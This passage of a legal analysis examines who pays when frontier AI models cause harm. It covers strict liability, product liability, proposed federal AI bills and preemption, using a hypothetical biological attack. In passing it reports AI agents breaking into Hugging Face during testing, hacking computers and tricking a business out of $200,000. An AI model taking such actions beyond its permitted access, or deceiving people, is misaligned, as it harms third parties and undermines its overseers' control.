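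Governments can pay victims when companies and insurers cannot. Haykel discusses no-fault funds, which compensate people quickly without deciding who was to blame. After the 11 September attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover. It also created a fund that paid about $7 billion to injured people and the families of the dead, most of whom gave up the right to sue. Taxpayers financed the fund, so it gave the airlines no reason to be more careful. A fund for AI could instead charge each developer according to the risk of its models, but its managers would need the risk estimates that insurers lack.

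## Strict liability, federal duty-of-care bills and preemption

In October 2026 the Trump administration endorsed lawsuits as a way to keep AI safe and preferred them to new regulation, Stanciuc reported in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected conflict over who would pay. Who pays depends on which rules the courts apply. Negligence is the default, but a court or legislature could impose strict liability, which would make developers pay without proof of carelessness. Congress could also create a federal duty of care or preempt victims' state-law claims.

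### Strict liability for a dangerous activity

Weil argues that courts should treat training and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then be strictly liable for the physical harm their models cause, just as companies that blast rock are strictly liable for the harm their blasting causes.

Strict liability would remove the hardest part of the case for the 80 victims. They would not have to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and the developer's tests, disclosure and safeguards would be no defence. Causation would also be easier to prove, because the victims would compare the release with no release, rather than with a release that had one more safeguard. They would still lose if the attackers could have built the weapon without the model.

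Courts could adopt this rule without legislation, but the existing test fits misuse poorly. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. People who build a biological weapon are not taking reasonable care, so the developer would argue that their conduct, not the model's release, created the danger. Weil's argument is stronger when a model causes harm that nobody asked for and no known precaution would have prevented.

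Under strict liability, a jury would not have to decide whether the developer was careless, but some of the uncertainty from the inconclusive tests would remain. To decide whether strict liability applies, a judge would have to determine whether releasing such models creates a *highly significant* risk, and the tests do not show whether it does.

Only a few companies train frontier models, but the Restatement's commentary treats distributing electricity as a common activity even where one company does it, because the wires reach most homes. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could likewise argue that its activity is in common usage because it reaches so many people.

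Courts have ruled both ways. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up stored explosives near Anchorage to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court held those responsible for storing the explosives strictly liable for the damage, even though the thieves had set them off. In *Martin v. Harrington & Richardson* (1984), however, a federal appeals court applying Illinois law refused to extend strict liability to selling handguns, because the doctrine covers using a dangerous thing rather than selling it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers looks a little more like the keeper of the explosives, and one that publishes the weights looks more like the gun maker.

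Judge Richard Posner explained in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) that when care cannot make an activity safe, strict liability gives a company a reason to do less of it or to do it differently, because the company must pay for harm even if it was careful. He declined to hold the shipper of a toxic chemical strictly liable for a leak from a tank car near Chicago because ordinary care could have prevented it. If Weil is right that nobody yet knows how to make frontier models reliably safe, Posner's reasoning supports him.

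### Benefits to people who do not pay

Ramakrishnan objects that a strictly liable developer gets no credit for its model's benefits to outsiders. Suppose a release would earn the developer $300 million, benefit others by $2 billion, and carry a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the release leaves society $1.3 billion better off on average. A strictly liable developer that could pay in full would expect to lose $700 million, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, a court that counted the benefits to others could find the release reasonable, in which case the developer would go ahead.

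If other people would gain only $100 million, society would lose $600 million on average from the model's release. A strictly liable developer would again withhold the model, this time rightly. A developer facing a negligence suit would withhold it only if it expected a jury to find the release careless.

Choosing between negligence and strict liability is harder when the probability of catastrophe could be anything from 0.001% to 1%. Under negligence, a jury has to estimate that probability years later from evidence that supports several answers. Under strict liability, the developer makes its own estimate before release and pays for the harm if it is wrong. This is an advantage for risks that testing has not ruled out, because the developer knows more about them than any jury will. The advantage is smaller when the developer could not pay for the whole catastrophe.

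### Product liability as a middle course

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. It requires a defect, so it is narrower than Weil's proposal, but in some states victims have to prove less than they would for negligence. Bystanders can usually sue too. Many courts decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless.

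California's rule is more favourable to victims. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's Supreme Court held that once a plaintiff proves that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If the evidence about the hypothetical model were evenly balanced, the developer would lose under *Barker* but win a negligence case. Of all the rules in American tort law, this one comes closest to treating inconclusive tests the way developers' own safety policies do.

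The victims would first have to persuade the court that the model is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* finds that courts are beginning to accept this and cites the ruling on the Character.AI chatbot as its example. The developer would also argue that the design did not cause the injuries, because the attackers had to get around it.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because product liability mostly covers things that a company sells or otherwise supplies. A developer can cause harm with a model it has never released, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing. Thieves could also steal a model and use it in an attack. Negligence covers both careless testing and careless security. This argument counts against product liability more than against Weil's proposal, since a court could define the dangerous activity as training or holding the model.

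Two proposals would establish that AI models are products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and their announcement, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, lists this change first. Bexis identifies four grounds for liability in the bill: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. Individuals and state attorneys general could sue in federal court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

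The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would give the 80 victims a federal claim, but they would still have to prove a defect. The heading of the bill's main section refers to harm to a "business or consumer", and the developer might also argue that people who never used the model are neither. That argument would be weak, since courts rarely let a heading decide what a statute means.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for states in July. The bill treats the frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably alters it". That wording would help victims of attackers who had retrained a published model, because developers know that people do this. The bill lists factors for courts to use in deciding when a model is defective, including how well humans can control it. It would make developers,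 distributors and deployers jointly liable, and would add to existing tort law without replacing it. If a court judged the hypothetical model's safeguards by such factors, the victims could win without showing that the developer chose those safeguards carelessly.

### A federal duty of care

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would have given AI developers a federal duty of care. They were Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, majority leader John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that companies would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could have challenged that decision in federal court. Reuters'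 *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

Unlike negligence, a duty of this kind would be enforced by the government before anyone was hurt, and the developer would have to produce the proof. The hypothetical developer could show its tests and safeguards, which might satisfy a standard of reasonable steps, but the government could still have tried to block the release. Nothing in these reports suggests that the 80 victims could have sued under the federal duty, so after the attack they would have depended on state law.

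The scope of the duty would also depend heavily on the word "known" in Rozen's headline. If the duty covered only known risks, the developer would argue that it had only a doubt, because no test had shown that its model could help attackers make a weapon. The victims' reading, that this was a known risk, is better, since the developer knew that attackers might use such a model this way and was unsure only how likely this was. A drafter could prevent the dispute by covering risks that a developer knows of *or has not ruled out*. Ordinary negligence already covers dangers that a reasonable developer ought to have known about, so a federal duty limited to known risks would be narrower than the state law it might displace.

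The text of the Senate AI bill had not been published by 14 September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks later the bipartisan talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) doubted that a bill would appear before the November elections.

Senator Marsha Blackburn had gone further in March with the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of almost 300 pages. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm and allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. A plaintiff would not have to propose a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". In the hypothetical case, foreseeability would be easy to prove, so the victims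 would focus on the design of the safeguards.

Blackburn's draft would help other people more, because it covers financial harm and psychological anguish as well as injury and property damage. The hotel that lost bookings after the attack and the people who spent a month wondering whether they were infected would have claims that negligence law usually denies them. Damages from a single attack could then far exceed the $400 million that the 80 victims might recover.

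Two proposals on AI agents followed in October. Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when agents hack into computers (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). In her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan presents the draft as a remedy for harm that developers' agents cause.

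The CLAIM Act therefore seems aimed at cases like the small business that an agent tricked out of $200,000. It might do little for the victims of the biological attack, where people gave the instructions and the model gave advice. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act.

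Anthropic also gave lawmakers a draft bill. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government act against an advanced model only if there was an imminent, catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Critics objected that it would let companies decide how many deaths are acceptable. Limiting the government's powers would not by itself affect the victims' right to sue. But if "imminent" means that an attack is about to happen, the government could not have stopped the hypothetical release, which came fourteen months before the attack and was based on inconclusive tests.

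As of early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Rossini (2026) wrote in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* on 2 December that essential gaps in liability remained, especially for model developers.

### A federal test for acceptable risk

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July with Trahan and others. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year, as the state disclosure laws do, but unlike those laws it also defines how much risk is acceptable. Licensed private assessors would examine whether the largest developers had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of each.

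The federal bill's test resembles Learned Hand's formula, but it compares the model's total benefits with its total remaining risk instead of judging each precaution separately. Suppose the hypothetical model is worth $3 billion to society and carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion attack. Its benefits exceed the $1 billion of expected harm, so it passes the bill's test. But a $5 million safeguard that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $500 million, so a developer that omitted it would be negligent under Hand's formula. A model could therefore pass the bill's test and still give rise to a good negligence claim.

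The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a release that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending" one. The attack itself need not be imminent. A model that attackers could misuse at any time presents a risk now, so the secretary could argue for stopping the hypothetical release even though the attack was more than a year away. But the risk must also be foreseeable and material. If the developer demanded a hearing, the secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order, which inconclusive tests might not provide.

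LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its wording may change. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later.

### How federal law displaces a tort claim

Most of these proposals would also displace some state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt a state statute, such as California's SB 53, with or without preempting the state's negligence law.

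If Congress displaced only the disclosure laws, the 80 victims could still sue. They might lose the model report and the published framework as evidence, unless federal law required similar documents, as the FRONTIER Act would. If Congress displaced their negligence claims without creating a federal claim, they would recover nothing from the developer.

Congress can preempt state negligence claims without using the word "negligence". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery. A federal law barred states from imposing any "requirement" on medical devices that differed from the federal ones. The US Supreme Court held that a state's negligence law imposes requirements too, because a verdict against a manufacturer requires it to act differently. Since the FDA had approved the catheter, the patient's claims failed. By contrast, in *Sprietsma*, the motorboat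 propeller case, federal law barred states from enforcing "a law or regulation" on boat safety, and the Court held that this wording did not cover common-law claims.

A federal AI law that barred states from imposing any requirement concerning catastrophic risk could therefore end the victims' case. It would invalidate the state disclosure statutes, which impose such requirements. The developer would then cite *Riegel* to argue that a verdict for the victims would also be a barred requirement.

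Federal law may preempt tort claims even when a statute contains a clause preserving them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that a state rule is also preempted if nobody could obey both it and the federal rule, or if it obstructs Congress's aims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a crash claimed that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court rejected her claim even though the federal safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict requiring airbags would have obstructed that plan.

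Suppose a federal agency had reviewed the hypothetical model and let the developer release it because early access for medical researchers was worth the remaining doubt. The developer would compare that decision to the airbag rule. The victims would cite *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), where the Supreme Court allowed a claim over a missing shoulder belt because regulators had no important reason for giving manufacturers a choice. The developer's argument would be weak if the agency had merely failed to object to the release. The victims could also invoke what the Congressional Research Service calls the presumption against preemption, under which courts require clear evidence that Congress meant to displace a state's traditional powers. The Supreme Court has applied that presumption only some of the time.

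### What the drafts preserve

| Proposal | State disclosure laws | Victims' negligence claims |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Keeps them unless they conflict with it | Keeps them unless they conflict with it |
| Blackburn's draft | Displaces state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | Keeps them expressly |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Probably displaces them | Probably keeps them |
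| Senate talks | Would displace state laws on some catastrophic risks | Would depend on the wording |

The AI LEAD Act's rule, explained in Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, is the mildest of the four. Blackburn's draft displaces more state legislation but gives victims the clearest protection. According to National Law Review, it would override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk while leaving the common law in place. Barnes & Thornburg quote the clause, which protects any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", and that plainly includes negligence.

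Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. California might argue that the obligations in SB 53 are not "new", but the section bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing ones. According to Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill displaces state law only where the bill itself takes over that law's function.

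The section preserves "generally applicable" laws that do not target AI developers, and negligence is such a law. But it does not mention tort claims by name, and the phrase "other requirement" is close to the wording under which the patient lost in *Riegel*. Whether the 80 victims' claim is preempted could therefore depend on what they say the developer should have done. A claim that it should have delayed the release or added a safeguard would fall outside all three areas. If they argued that it should have hired outside evaluators or warned the public more clearly, the developer would reply that the verdict would create a state rule about audits or disclosure.

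The three areas do not include the decision to release a model, so the July text also seems to leave a state free to ban unreasonably risky releases, as New York's original RAISE Act did. It is unclear whether the sponsors intended this.

The Senate talks worried supporters of state law more. According to Rozen, part of the proposal would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, and one aide's example was the use of AI to design biological weapons. If the final wording had covered tort claims, victims would have lost the only law under which they could get compensation and been left with a federal duty that they apparently could not enforce.

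### One national standard or many

Technology companies argue that a model reaches every state at once and should face one set of rules. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has led the campaign for preemption. It had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

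The argument is reasonable for paperwork, since little is gained by making a company report the same incident to different deadlines in New York and California. It also has some force for negligence, because a developer cannot release a model in only the states whose juries would approve, so the strictest state could in effect set the standard for the whole country. But carmakers face the same problem, and they have long sold one design nationwide under fifty states' tort laws.

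The White House's proposed framework of early 2026 went beyond making the rules uniform. According to The Fulcrum, it said developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. That rule would defeat the 80 victims' claims whether a state or the federal government applied it. It is also hard to reconcile with the administration's later enthusiasm for lawsuits, unless those lawsuits are meant mainly for AI agents that cause harm on their own. LawAI, a legal research institute, had taken nearly the opposite position, warning senators that existing law would do too little to deter criminal misuse of AI.

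Supporters of state law want Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter in which it and many other groups urged the Senate not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who complained that the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". That draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

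State negligence law also protects against mistakes by Congress or a federal agency. If federal evaluators missed a danger and approved a model, victims could still ask a jury to decide whether the developer should have noticed it. Preempting those claims would make federal review the only safeguard and leave injured people to bear the losses from its errors.

Congress can make filing requirements uniform and still let victims seek compensation. In 2025 Ball drafted a federal statute that would have prevented a patchwork of state AI rules for three years while reinforcing the common law. Under a law like this, the hypothetical developer would file one set of documents with the federal government, and the 80 victims could quote them to a jury in California.
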